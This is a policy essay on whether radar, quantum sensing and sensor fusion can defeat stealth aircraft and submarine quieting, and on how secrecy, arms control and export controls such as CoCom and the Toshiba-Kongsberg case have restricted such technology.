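### From detection to a missile hit

A defender normally uses one radar to search and another, with a shorter wavelength and a narrower beam, to guide the missile. Stealth can therefore protect an aircraft even after the defender has detected it. A low-frequency radar may detect the aircraft 150 km away, but if the guidance radar cannot track it beyond 20 km, most missile sites will never be able to fire at it.

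On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, a Serbian battery shot down an American F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. The battery used the S-125, a Soviet missile system designed around 1960. According to the battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, a P-18 search radar with a wavelength of about two metres detected the aircraft at a little over 20 km, less than two minutes' flying time away. The guidance radar then tracked it at about 13 km and the battery fired two missiles.

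According to most accounts, the F-117s had been flying predictable routes, no jamming aircraft was close enough to protect them that night, and the battery survived by moving often and switching its radars on only briefly. Other details are disputed. Some people say the crew modified the P-18 to use longer waves than normal, while others deny that any modification mattered. Another explanation is that the aircraft's open bomb doors briefly enlarged its radar echo. Early reports credited Tamara, VERA's predecessor, but nobody has shown that Yugoslavia had one.

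The loss proved that an old system could shoot down a stealth aircraft at short range, but not that low-frequency radar had defeated stealth, since the F-117 had to come almost overhead before the battery could hit it. NATO flew about 38,000 sorties in the campaign and lost only one other crewed aircraft to enemy fire, a non-stealthy F-16.

### Quantum radar and sensor fusion

Claims about the end of stealth most often concern quantum radar. In its best-known form, quantum illumination, the radar generates pairs of entangled signals, whose properties are more strongly correlated than classical physics allows. It transmits one signal from each pair, keeps the other, and compares the kept signal with whatever comes back, which helps it distinguish a real echo from noise.

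In theory, this can help as much as transmitting four times the energy. Detection range grows with the fourth root of transmitted energy, so a fourfold gain extends range by only 41%. A radar that could detect a stealth aircraft at 40 km would now detect it at 57 km.

Even that gain is available only for extremely weak signals, with about one photon or less in each independent slice of the transmission. A radar with a bandwidth of one gigahertz sends about a billion slices a second. With one photon per slice, at the frequency in the Academy's example, it would transmit about two millionths of a billionth of a watt. If this replaced the one-megawatt transmitter and nothing else changed, the range against an ordinary target would fall from 472 km to less than five metres. The radar could collect echoes for longer, but an aircraft moving at 250 metres a second crosses each of the radar's 15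 cm range steps in less than a thousandth of a second. *Quantum Radar and Research Assessment* (2025) also stresses that range depends on transmitted energy, and calculates that a quantum radar would have a much shorter range than a conventional one.

*Analytical performance evaluation of quantum radar architectures* (2026) identifies another problem. Comparing an echo with the signal the radar has kept requires knowing when the echo will arrive, and so how far away the target is. The original method is therefore impractical for searching for an aircraft at an unknown distance. Newer designs avoid this problem by measuring the two signals separately and comparing the records afterwards, but they lose some of the quantum advantage.

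A more hopeful review, *Quantum Radar* (2025), reports steady progress in the cooling, amplifiers and signal processing that quantum radar needs, and expects practical systems eventually. Better engineering would help achieve the theoretical gain but would not increase it. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that quantum technologies will eliminate the advantage of stealth aircraft. Yet it advises scepticism about quantum radar because of the technology's limited range and susceptibility to noise, and expects such radar to assist conventional radar in niche environments.

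Its stronger argument concerns sensor fusion, in which machine learning combines weak signals from different instruments. Pooling the echoes from ten identical receivers gives at best ten times the signal, which extends range by 78%. Combining different kinds of sensor may do more, because one can make up for another's weakness. For example, an infrared camera can supply the precision that a low-frequency radar lacks, and the radar can reduce the area the camera has to search. If the radar narrows an aircraft's direction to six degrees, a camera with a two-degree view needs three looks to cover that part of the horizon, instead of 180 to cover all of it.

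Fusion is therefore a more plausible threat to stealth than quantum radar. But the trials CSIS describes involved submerged objects, tunnels and navigation, not stealth aircraft, and CSIS gives no detection ranges or false alarm rates. An air force could test such a system against its own stealth aircraft and keep the results secret, so the lack of published evidence is only weakly reassuring.

### Stealth aircraft over Iran

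Israel and the United States have used stealth aircraft extensively against Iran since June 2025. In that month's war, Israel's first-day strikes destroyed numerous air defences, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). Seven American B-2 stealth bombers later attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Olay reported in *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites* that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran's missile systems apparently "did not see us". But the Americans also used decoys and sent fighters ahead of the bombers, and Israel had already been bombing the defences for days. Because these measures were combined, the raid's success does not show how much stealth contributed.

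The war that began on 28 February 2026 lasted longer and gave Iran more chances to hit aircraft. TWZ's *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized* (2026) counted 39 American aircraft lost in 39 days and more than 13,000 sorties, or about three per thousand sorties. Fighting continued at a lower level after a ceasefire in April. By 5 October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 81 aircraft lost or damaged, including 45 MQ-9 drones, which are slow and not stealthy. The list includes accidents, friendly fire and aircraft hit on the ground. One stealth fighter, an F-35A, is listed as damaged over Iran, and no stealth aircraft are listed as destroyed.

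That F-35A made an emergency landing on 19 March. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire had hit it, but the US military confirmed only the landing and an investigation. Iran released a video that appeared to show an infrared system tracking and hitting the aircraft. TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* (2026) could not verify the video and did not rule out friendly fire. It noted that infrared missiles can give pilots very little warning, and that American aircraft had begun flying deeper into Iran and attacking from closer range.

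Iran later fired a missile at another F-35, over the Strait of Hormuz, and missed. The Yeshiva World's *Incident That Alarmed The Pentagon* (2026), relaying an Axios report, said the prevailing assessment was that Iran had aimed it optically or by heat, or had fired it as a warning. If these accounts are right, the danger came from short-range sensors that stealth was not mainly designed to defeat. Iran is also a fairly easy test of stealth, because Russia or China would have more radars, more missiles and a better chance of keeping them working.

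### What the loss of stealth would change

Small differences in loss rates add up over a conventional campaign. If each aircraft flies 30 missions and has a one in 1,000 chance of being shot down on each, 97% of the force survives. At one in 100, 74% survives, and at one in 20, only 21% does. An air force would change its methods long before it lost that many aircraft, for instance by jamming more heavily or attacking fewer targets.

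The Mitchell Institute's *Survivability in the Digital Age* (2017) expected about a quarter of American combat aircraft to be stealthy by 2022. That share understates their importance, because stealth aircraft can attack air defences at the start of a war and make the sky safer for the rest. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* contrasts Israel, which won air superiority over Iran in less than four days, with Russia, which failed to win it over Ukraine. Stealth was only one of many differences between the two air forces, which also included training and flexibility. Without stealth, an American campaign against a strong opponent might look more like Russia's, with a slower start and greater reliance on long-range missiles.

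Detecting stealth aircraft affects the nuclear balance less than detecting submarines does, because bombers do not rely on stealth to survive a first strike. A bomber on the ground is at a known base, and it survives by taking off before the missiles arrive or by having moved elsewhere. A radar that detects stealth aircraft makes it harder for the surviving bombers to reach their targets, but it doesn't help an attacker destroy bombers on the runway.

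Even then, some bombers could retaliate. The B-52, which has never been stealthy, carries nuclear cruise missiles that it can launch from outside enemy air defences. Those missiles rely partly on small radar cross-sections to avoid detection, so a radar good enough to expose a B-2 might expose them too. The United States would still have its submarine-launched and land-based ballistic missiles, which do not depend on stealth aircraft.

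## Judging whether a technology can be held back

If a government concludes that a technology would expose its submarines or aircraft, whether it can hold that technology back depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

- Is there a chokepoint, an input that the technology cannot do without and that few suppliers can make? If so, the government can restrict that input and leave the rest of the trade alone.
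- How many states can supply it? If each supplier has a 90% chance of keeping to a ban, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep to it is 73% with three suppliers and 35% with ten.
- Can an outsider tell military use from civilian use? If not, a ban must either cover civilian trade or leave a gap for military buyers.
- How long would a denied state need to build its own? Most restrictions only buy time.
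- Does the rival gain anything from the limit? If it gains nothing, it has every reason to smuggle, steal or develop the technology itself.

Export control does not need the rival's consent, so its success depends mainly on whether there is a chokepoint, how many suppliers there are and how long a denied state would take to develop the technology itself. A negotiated limit can work without a chokepoint, but the rival has to benefit from it, and the parties need a way to check that others are complying (verification).

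### Telling military use from civilian use

Almost all military technology is dual-use to some degree, yet governments have managed to limit some kinds and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which depends on what the two look like, how states develop and deploy them, and how quickly states can convert one into the other. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspection riskier, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

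Long-range rockets became easier to limit as the military and civilian versions grew apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits. (Vaynman, in earlier work with Andrew Coe, gave the credit to better spy satellites. Both changes probably helped.)

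Anti-satellite weapons were hard to restrict because, by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on these weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Arms control faces what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions look alike. They examined 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. The table counts the cases in which states reached some agreement.

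| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to tell apart | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| Military version hard to tell apart | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of verification. On these figures, being able to tell the versions apart matters more than how widely states use the technology. But some of the sixteen agreements were quite modest, and three were restrictions that victors imposed on defeated countries. Vaynman and Volpe also classified the cases themselves.

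Their data leave out components, stealth and manufacturing tools, which make up much of what a government worried about detection would want to restrict. They expect most of these technologies to fall in the dead zone. They add that states have had little to gain from mutual restraint over these technologies, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence that verification was the obstacle.

Export controls don't require inspecting a rival's bases, but they are also harder to apply when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, because a licensing officer may be unable to tell what a buyer will do with a machine. Wide use is a problem too, because a ban does more economic harm when more industries need the machine. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states might do better to limit behaviour than possession. For example, two navies might agree not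 to trail each other's missile submarines while keeping the equipment to do so. However, states may discover a violation only after it has done harm.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors could often tell military from civilian use if states let them look closely enough. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that helps the inspectors' side to attack.

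Their mathematical model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep to a deal if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*λ* is the chance that a year of secret work produces the new weapon, and *τ* is the chance that monitors catch a year's work that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of a year's work. *S* is what the two sides together save by having a deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, because success reveals the weapon and failure may still lead to discovery. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

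Suppose that *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *S* is 20. If a year's work has a 10% chance of success, monitors need to catch at least 33% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, they need to catch 88%.

Too much monitoring can endanger the inspected state's security. If inspections that caught more than 60% of attempts would expose so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, the two sides could make a deal over the slower weapon, but not over the faster one, which requires a higher detection rate.

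In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

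Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

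It is hard to see how a similar device could work for undersea sensors. A navy that showed inspectors all its seabed microphones, to prove it had kept to a limit, would also show them where it had none. An enemy submarine could then pass through the gaps.

### Five technologies compared

The table applies the five questions to technologies that governments have restricted or might want to restrict. The uranium row draws on detailed histories of national programmes, while the other rows are rougher judgements. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. States usually concentrate uranium-235 with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate this lighter isotope from the rest.

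| Technology | Chokepoint | Possible suppliers | Military use distinct from civilian? | Time to build one's own | Would a rival gain from a shared limit? | Most promising restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium | Once strong, now weak | Nearly all states could make basic centrifuges | Only with inspection, because the same plant can make reactor fuel | Years, depending largely on organisation | Yes, if its neighbours also stay unarmed | Inspected non-proliferation |
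| Large missile-tracking radars | No single one | A few advanced states | Yes, but not always from other military uses | Several years, in view of satellites | Yes, if it fears missile defences | Negotiated limit |
| Submarine propeller machine tools | Precise multi-axis machines and their controls | A few industrial states | No, they also shape civilian propellers | Probably several years | Very little | Export denial |
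| Hydrophones (underwater microphones) | None for ordinary models | Many states | No, oil prospectors and biologists use them | Months for simple ones, years for the best arrays | Perhaps, but neither side could check | Countermeasures, with controls on the best arrays |
| Quantum magnetometers | Possibly some lasers and other parts | Several states with strong laboratories | No, geologists and doctors can use them | Unclear, because a long-range version may not be feasible | Perhaps, but neither side could check | Secrecy about military versions |

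Uranium enrichment shows how a chokepoint can disappear over time. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Kemp said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty was running a research programme, which seems to be why Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed.

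Yet most states that could make centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, have not made nuclear weapons. Kemp attributes this to norms against them and to the value these states place on good relations with countries such as the United States.

Uranium enrichment is also hard to verify. Kemp found that centrifuges make a secret programme extremely hard to detect, and Iran kept its own secret for more than 15 years after receiving its first centrifuge designs in 1987. Coe and Vaynman treat enrichment plants as large, few and difficult to disguise, so that inspecting them reveals little about a country's other forces, but that may be true only of plants that a government has declared.

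Large radars are the best candidates for a negotiated limit because their construction is visible to satellites. However, their military uses are difficult to tell apart, since a radar that warns of an attack can resemble one that guides missile defences.

Machine tools are the best candidates for export denial because few firms make the most precise ones. But one willing seller can be enough to defeat a ban, as Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway showed when they supplied the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Ordinary hydrophones have so many sellers and civilian buyers that a ban would mostly burden people who have no interest in submarines.

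### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on what the defender does with it. Suppose a rival could field a new sensor immediately with imported parts, but would need four years to make the parts itself. An export ban that delays the rival by four years is worth having if the defender can field a countermeasure, such as a quieter submarine, in three. If the countermeasure takes ten years, the rival will have six years to use the sensor.

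| Countermeasure ready after | Years exposed without the ban | Years exposed with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| 5 years (a three-year project that starts two years late) | 5 | 1 |
| 10 years | 10 | 6 |

In the middle row, the defender waits two years to start work because it thinks the ban gives it time, and is then exposed for a year that a prompt start would have avoided.

In the ten-year case, the ban's value depends on the kind of threat. A rival that plans to attack at a moment of its choosing may need only one good opportunity, so six years of exposure could be as bad as ten. A shorter exposure helps if the danger is a crisis that could come in any year. If each exposed year carried a 1% chance of disaster, cutting the exposure from ten years to six would lower the total risk from 9.6% to 5.9%. The government would have to weigh that reduction against lost trade and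 the chance that its rival will build its own industry, which would make the next ban less effective.

The length of the delay is usually the most uncertain number. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that some analysts think German scientists' work on centrifuges and other technology sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by perhaps five to ten years. If so, denying a state skilled people can delay it by more than the four years in the example. But the range is wide, and it can't simply be applied to the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium and needed no centrifuges. Delays also shrink as general engineering improves. A ban on centrifuge parts that delayed a state by many years in 1965 might have delayed it by far fewer in 1990.

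### Stability or advantage

A restriction can delay a rival and still make nuclear war more likely. Governments often describe controls that mainly protect their own lead as stabilising. In a US State Department paper, Ford (2020) defended denying advanced technology to China as a way to preserve strategic stability, which he defined broadly as no great power having a significant incentive to use force against another. The paper focuses on what China might do if it gained a military lead, and much less on how an American lead affects China's fears.

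Those fears matter most for retaliatory forces. If a rival has five missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is 59%. Better machine tools that made the submarines quieter and cut the chance of finding each to 50% would reduce the chance of finding all five to 3%. Denying the rival those tools keeps its deterrent insecure and gives it a reason to launch its missiles at the first sign of attack.

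*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have often pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did in negotiating the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A selfish motive does not show that a limit is harmful, so it is more useful to ask how the limit affects each side's ability to retaliate.

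Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, offers the main defence of preserving a lead. He argues that a technology's effect depends on who has it. In his view, the United States and its allies are broadly satisfied with the international order and would use an advantage to deter attacks, whereas Russia and China want to change that order and might use an advantage to seize territory, starting a war that could turn nuclear. Kroenig therefore wants export controls to keep emerging military technology from both countries.

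Kroenig points out that the United States did not attack its great-power rivals when it was dominant after the Cold War, and cites research linking equal power with conflict. He also notes that Moscow started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents.

The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the Berlin and Cuba crises of the early 1960s, so its lead did not prevent them. The lead may have helped keep them from becoming wars, but we can't tell that from the number of crises. The research on equal power covers international conflict in general and offers little evidence about what a nuclear-armed state does when it fears losing its ability to retaliate.

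As Kroenig argues, such a state has choices besides striking first or waiting to be disarmed. But one of them is to put its missiles on higher alert, which makes an accidental war more likely. A rival also can't safely rely on American restraint. Trinkunas and Lin cite the historian Francis Gavin's observation that the United States has never truly accepted being deterred, and that its Cold War planners tried to make nuclear war winnable.

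The case for a lead is stronger for conventional forces. If China could reliably detect stealth aircraft, it might be more confident of taking Taiwan. Denying it that ability could help prevent a war without exposing its missile submarines. Denying a rival the sensors to find one's own missile submarines is even easier to defend, because it protects the ability to retaliate. The case for a lead is weakest when the technology would make the rival's retaliatory forces safer.

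Some analysts doubt that negotiated limits offer an alternative. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because America's rivals oppose any stability that preserves the status quo. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published Trachtenberg's essay, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical, and complains that Washington tends to overlook violations. These are good reasons to demand verification, but "impossible" is too strong. The Soviet Union also wanted to change the international order, yet it agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles under inspection.

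Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, suggests that letting some technologies spread can reduce the fear that one state's defences cause in another, particularly if arms control limits the qualities of weapons as well as their numbers. Spreading the machine tools that make missile submarines quieter carries a risk, because the same tools can quieten attack submarines, which hunt other countries' missile submarines. A government that sells the tools makes its rival's deterrent safer but may make its own less safe.

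## Keeping detection and quieting technology from rivals: secrecy and export controls

A government that leads in a technology can try to keep its work secret without the cooperation of other states. Secrecy is not enough once several countries can supply the technology or companies want to sell it abroad, so governments also control exports.

### The secret seabed network

The United States kept its main system for finding Soviet submarines officially secret for about four decades. A layer of the deep ocean traps low-frequency sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. Late in 1950 the US Navy's research office hired the telephone company AT&T to build a system of hydrophones that would exploit this. According to Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *The Cold War*, the navy laid a prototype, a line of 40 hydrophones about 300 metres long, off the Bahamas in January 1952. It detected an American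 submarine in tests, and the navy then laid similar lines along both US coasts. By the mid-1970s the network, known as SOSUS, had 20 shore stations and about 3,500 staff.

Soviet scientists had discovered the sound channel independently in the 1940s, so secrecy could not protect the physics behind SOSUS, but it could hide how well the system worked. A Soviet admiral who knew how far away the Americans could hear his submarines would have had a strong reason to make them quieter.

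The Soviet Navy did little about submarine noise for a long time. According to *The Third Battle*, a history of Cold War submarine hunting (Cote 2000), American engineers had for about 20 years expected it to quieten its submarines, and were still surprised in 1976 by how loud the new Delta missile submarines were. Secrecy may have contributed to this delay, but quieting is also expensive. Cote describes how the American submarine *Gurnard* turned out noisy because of many small imperfections in parts from suppliers. The Soviet Navy had more trouble than the American one in getting shipyards to accept the quality control needed to prevent this.

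John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold naval messages to the Soviet Union from 1968 until his arrest in 1985. His information helped Soviet intelligence learn of SOSUS and its success. It also showed the Soviets how vulnerable their missile submarines were, which Cote says explained why their navy had begun to concentrate on protecting them. Marine Technology News notes that the United States made the network's existence public only in 1991. The Soviets had known about it for years by then.

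Secrets known to thousands of people rarely last for decades. If each of 3,500 people has a 1 in 50,000 chance of betraying a secret in any year, there is a 94% chance that at least one will do so within 40 years. Walker got his access by handling messages, so counting only the network's own staff would understate the risk.

Secrecy also limited scientific research. The navy let only a few oceanographers use SOSUS during the Cold War. When it widened access in the 1990s, scientists used the hydrophones to study undersea eruptions, whales and ocean temperatures.

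### The Soviet theory behind American stealth

A government can also fail to recognise what is worth hiding. *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962) set out a way to calculate how objects scatter radio waves. Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in Moscow, and a Soviet publisher sold the book openly. The US Air Force had it translated about nine years later.

An aircraft's surfaces reflect radar waves somewhat like mirrors, while its edges scatter them in many directions. A designer can tilt the surfaces so that their reflections miss the radar, but the echo from the edges then matters much more. Ufimtsev's method calculates the echo from the edges and combines it with the echo from the surfaces.

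The surface and edge echoes are waves, so they can strengthen or cancel each other. If the surface echo has an amplitude of 3 and the edge echo 2, their combined amplitude can be anywhere from 1 to 5. The echo's power is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so it can vary by a factor of 25. A designer who can calculate only the surface echo may badly misjudge how visible an aircraft will be to radar.

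Greenspun (2016), in *History of Stealth Aircraft*, quotes the memoir of Ben Rich, who ran the advanced design division at the American aircraft maker Lockheed. Lockheed engineer Denys Overholser found the method deep inside the translated text and told Rich it would let them accurately calculate an aircraft's total radar cross-section. Lockheed later built the F-117.

The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* reports that Rich's memoir presents the idea as taken from the Russians. The Soviet Union had the theory for longer but did not build a comparable aircraft. Besides the theory, Lockheed needed powerful computers, suitable materials and a government willing to pay. Classifying the book might have delayed the Americans, though perhaps not for long, because the American mathematician Joseph Keller published a related theory the same year.

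### How a control list works

Export controls cover technology that a government cannot or does not want to keep secret. A control list names an item and usually a measurable threshold, such as a machine's precision or a computer's speed. An exporter needs a licence to sell anything above the threshold to certain countries. Officials decide whether to grant the licence based largely on who will use the item (the end user) and for what.

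In the 1980s, Western countries barred companies from selling the Soviet Union milling machines with more than two axes. An axis is a direction in which the machine can automatically move or turn the tool or workpiece. Two axes are enough to cut a flat outline, but a twisted propeller blade needs more.

According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), the US Defense Department asked whether a dual-use item suited its stated civilian purpose, whether there was evidence that the buyer did military work, how hard it would be to divert the item to military use, and whether anyone would notice. Officials often had to rely on the exporter's own documents for the answers.

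The rule on milling machines came from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, a supplier regime that the United States and its allies began operating in Paris in 1950. It kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. A member needed every other member's consent to sell the most sensitive dual-use goods to a communist country.

CoCom had little power to enforce this. It had no treaty and could not punish members, who were responsible for policing their own companies. It had a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. The United States wanted stricter controls than Western Europe and Japan, which traded more with the Soviet bloc and so had more to lose.

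CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar has more members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on common control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, even if all the others object. Under CoCom's rules, a single objection could block a sale.

The Wassenaar dual-use list includes hydrophones, towed arrays, active sonar and sensitive magnetometers. One of its criteria for towed arrays is a spacing of less than 12.5 metres between groups of hydrophones. An array can determine a sound's direction unambiguously only if the spacing is no more than half a wavelength. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so 12.5 metres is half a wavelength at 60 hertz. Closer spacing lets the array work at higher frequencies, where it can pick up more of a submarine's machinery noise.

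Companies prospecting for oil also tow arrays of hydrophones, often spaced 12.5 metres apart, so the threshold is close to the limit of ordinary civilian practice. If these companies need finer images of the seabed and move their hydrophones closer together, more of their arrays will need licences unless members change the rule.

### Computers that overtook their threshold

Export controls have covered civilian products that improve quickly, such as computers. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) describes a January 1996 policy that raised the threshold for most exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. The policy also sorted countries into four tiers by level of concern. In the tier that included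 China and Russia, sales to military buyers needed a licence at lower computer speeds than sales to civilian buyers.

The government had to keep raising the limits. Of those in the table, the first two applied to most exports and the other three to countries such as China and Russia.

| Date of change | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the level before 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 | 1 |
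| January 1996 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 19 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 57 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 127 |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) attributed that month's increase in the threshold, the sixth revision of the controls, to rapid advances in computing. But the threshold rose almost sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002, much faster than individual computers were improving.

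Buyers could also link several slower computers. Fourteen machines of 2,000 MTOPS, each within the 1996 threshold, have the same combined theoretical speed as one of 28,000. Linked machines lose time exchanging data, so they suit some calculations better than others. Even so, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in a December 2000 report that the ability to link computers had made the controls ineffective, and called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure.

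The government argued that fast computers had become too widely available to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 change lacked evidence for this and had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. The second criticism matters more, because a government that has not identified the military uses it wants to prevent cannot tell whether a new threshold still restricts them. If designing a quiet propeller takes a computer of 10,000 MTOPS, a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS does not prevent it, even if faster computers are scarce.

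International lists also change slowly. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2002 to raise their computer threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, and the United States applied that change a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Machine tools improve more slowly than computers and have fewer makers, so they are easier to control. Even so, the best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved machine tools. In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, for machines that could cut advanced propellers. Wrubel traces the request to Walker's spying, from which the Soviets had learned that propeller noise was giving their submarines away.

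Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine was two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided the computer controls and software. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export.

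Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was selling a simpler two-axis model to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials a similar story about its controls. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reported that lawyers hired by Toshiba later found the companies had downgraded the machines before shipping them, and Kongsberg employees had restored them in Leningrad. Even an inspector who examined the machines at the port might have missed the deception. Toshiba Machine then sold four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, describing them as drilling machines.

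Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials said that Kazuo Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, threatened to reveal it unless someone paid him. When nobody did, they said, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from several clues. MITI investigated in 1986, but Toshiba Machine employees lied and destroyed documents, and the ministry closed the case. It reopened the case after American newspapers reported the sale in 1987.

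The criminal penalties were light. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The convictions covered only parts and software supplied after the machines, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had expired. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

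A one-year ban on exports to communist countries hurt Toshiba Machine far more. King's College London puts its cost at over $100 million. If that figure means lost sales, and the company normally kept a fifth of its sales as profit, the ban cost it about $20 million in profit, while the nine-axis machines earned it about $3.5 million. The fine alone would not have deterred the company even if it were certain to be caught, but a company that expected such a ban would lose by cheating if its chance of being caught were above roughly 17%.

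The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group for up to five years, although investigators had no evidence that the parent company knew of the sale. American companies that depended on Toshiba parts lobbied against the ban. The Reagan administration also opposed it, arguing that the real problem was weak national controls (Reagan Library, 1987). Congress included a version of the sanctions in its 1988 trade act.

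Before the scandal, Japan's export controls were based largely on trust, according to a study by the NOMOS Corporation. A Tokyo court ruled in 1969 that MITI had no legal power to refuse exports for CoCom's reasons, though companies rarely challenged MITI afterwards. After the scandal, Japan gave MITI that power, made attempted violations a crime and increased MITI's licensing staff from 40 to 103. Japan also agreed to work with the United States on new ways to detect submarines.

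### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

The Pentagon said undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. A secret American assessment estimated that it would cost $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years, and that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years of propeller development. King's College London cites claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. Such a wide range suggests that nobody could separate the effect of the machines from the effects of everything else the Soviets were doing.

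The order of events shows that Soviet quieting had begun earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The Soviet Navy first deploys the Victor III, an attack submarine much quieter than the Americans expected |
| 1981 | The US Navy grasps how quiet the Victor III is; the companies sign contracts for the nine-axis machines |
| December 1983 | Two of the machines are in place in Leningrad |
| Mid-1984 | By this date the Soviets have launched the first Akula, a still quieter attack submarine |
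| Autumn 1984 | Technicians finish testing the machines |

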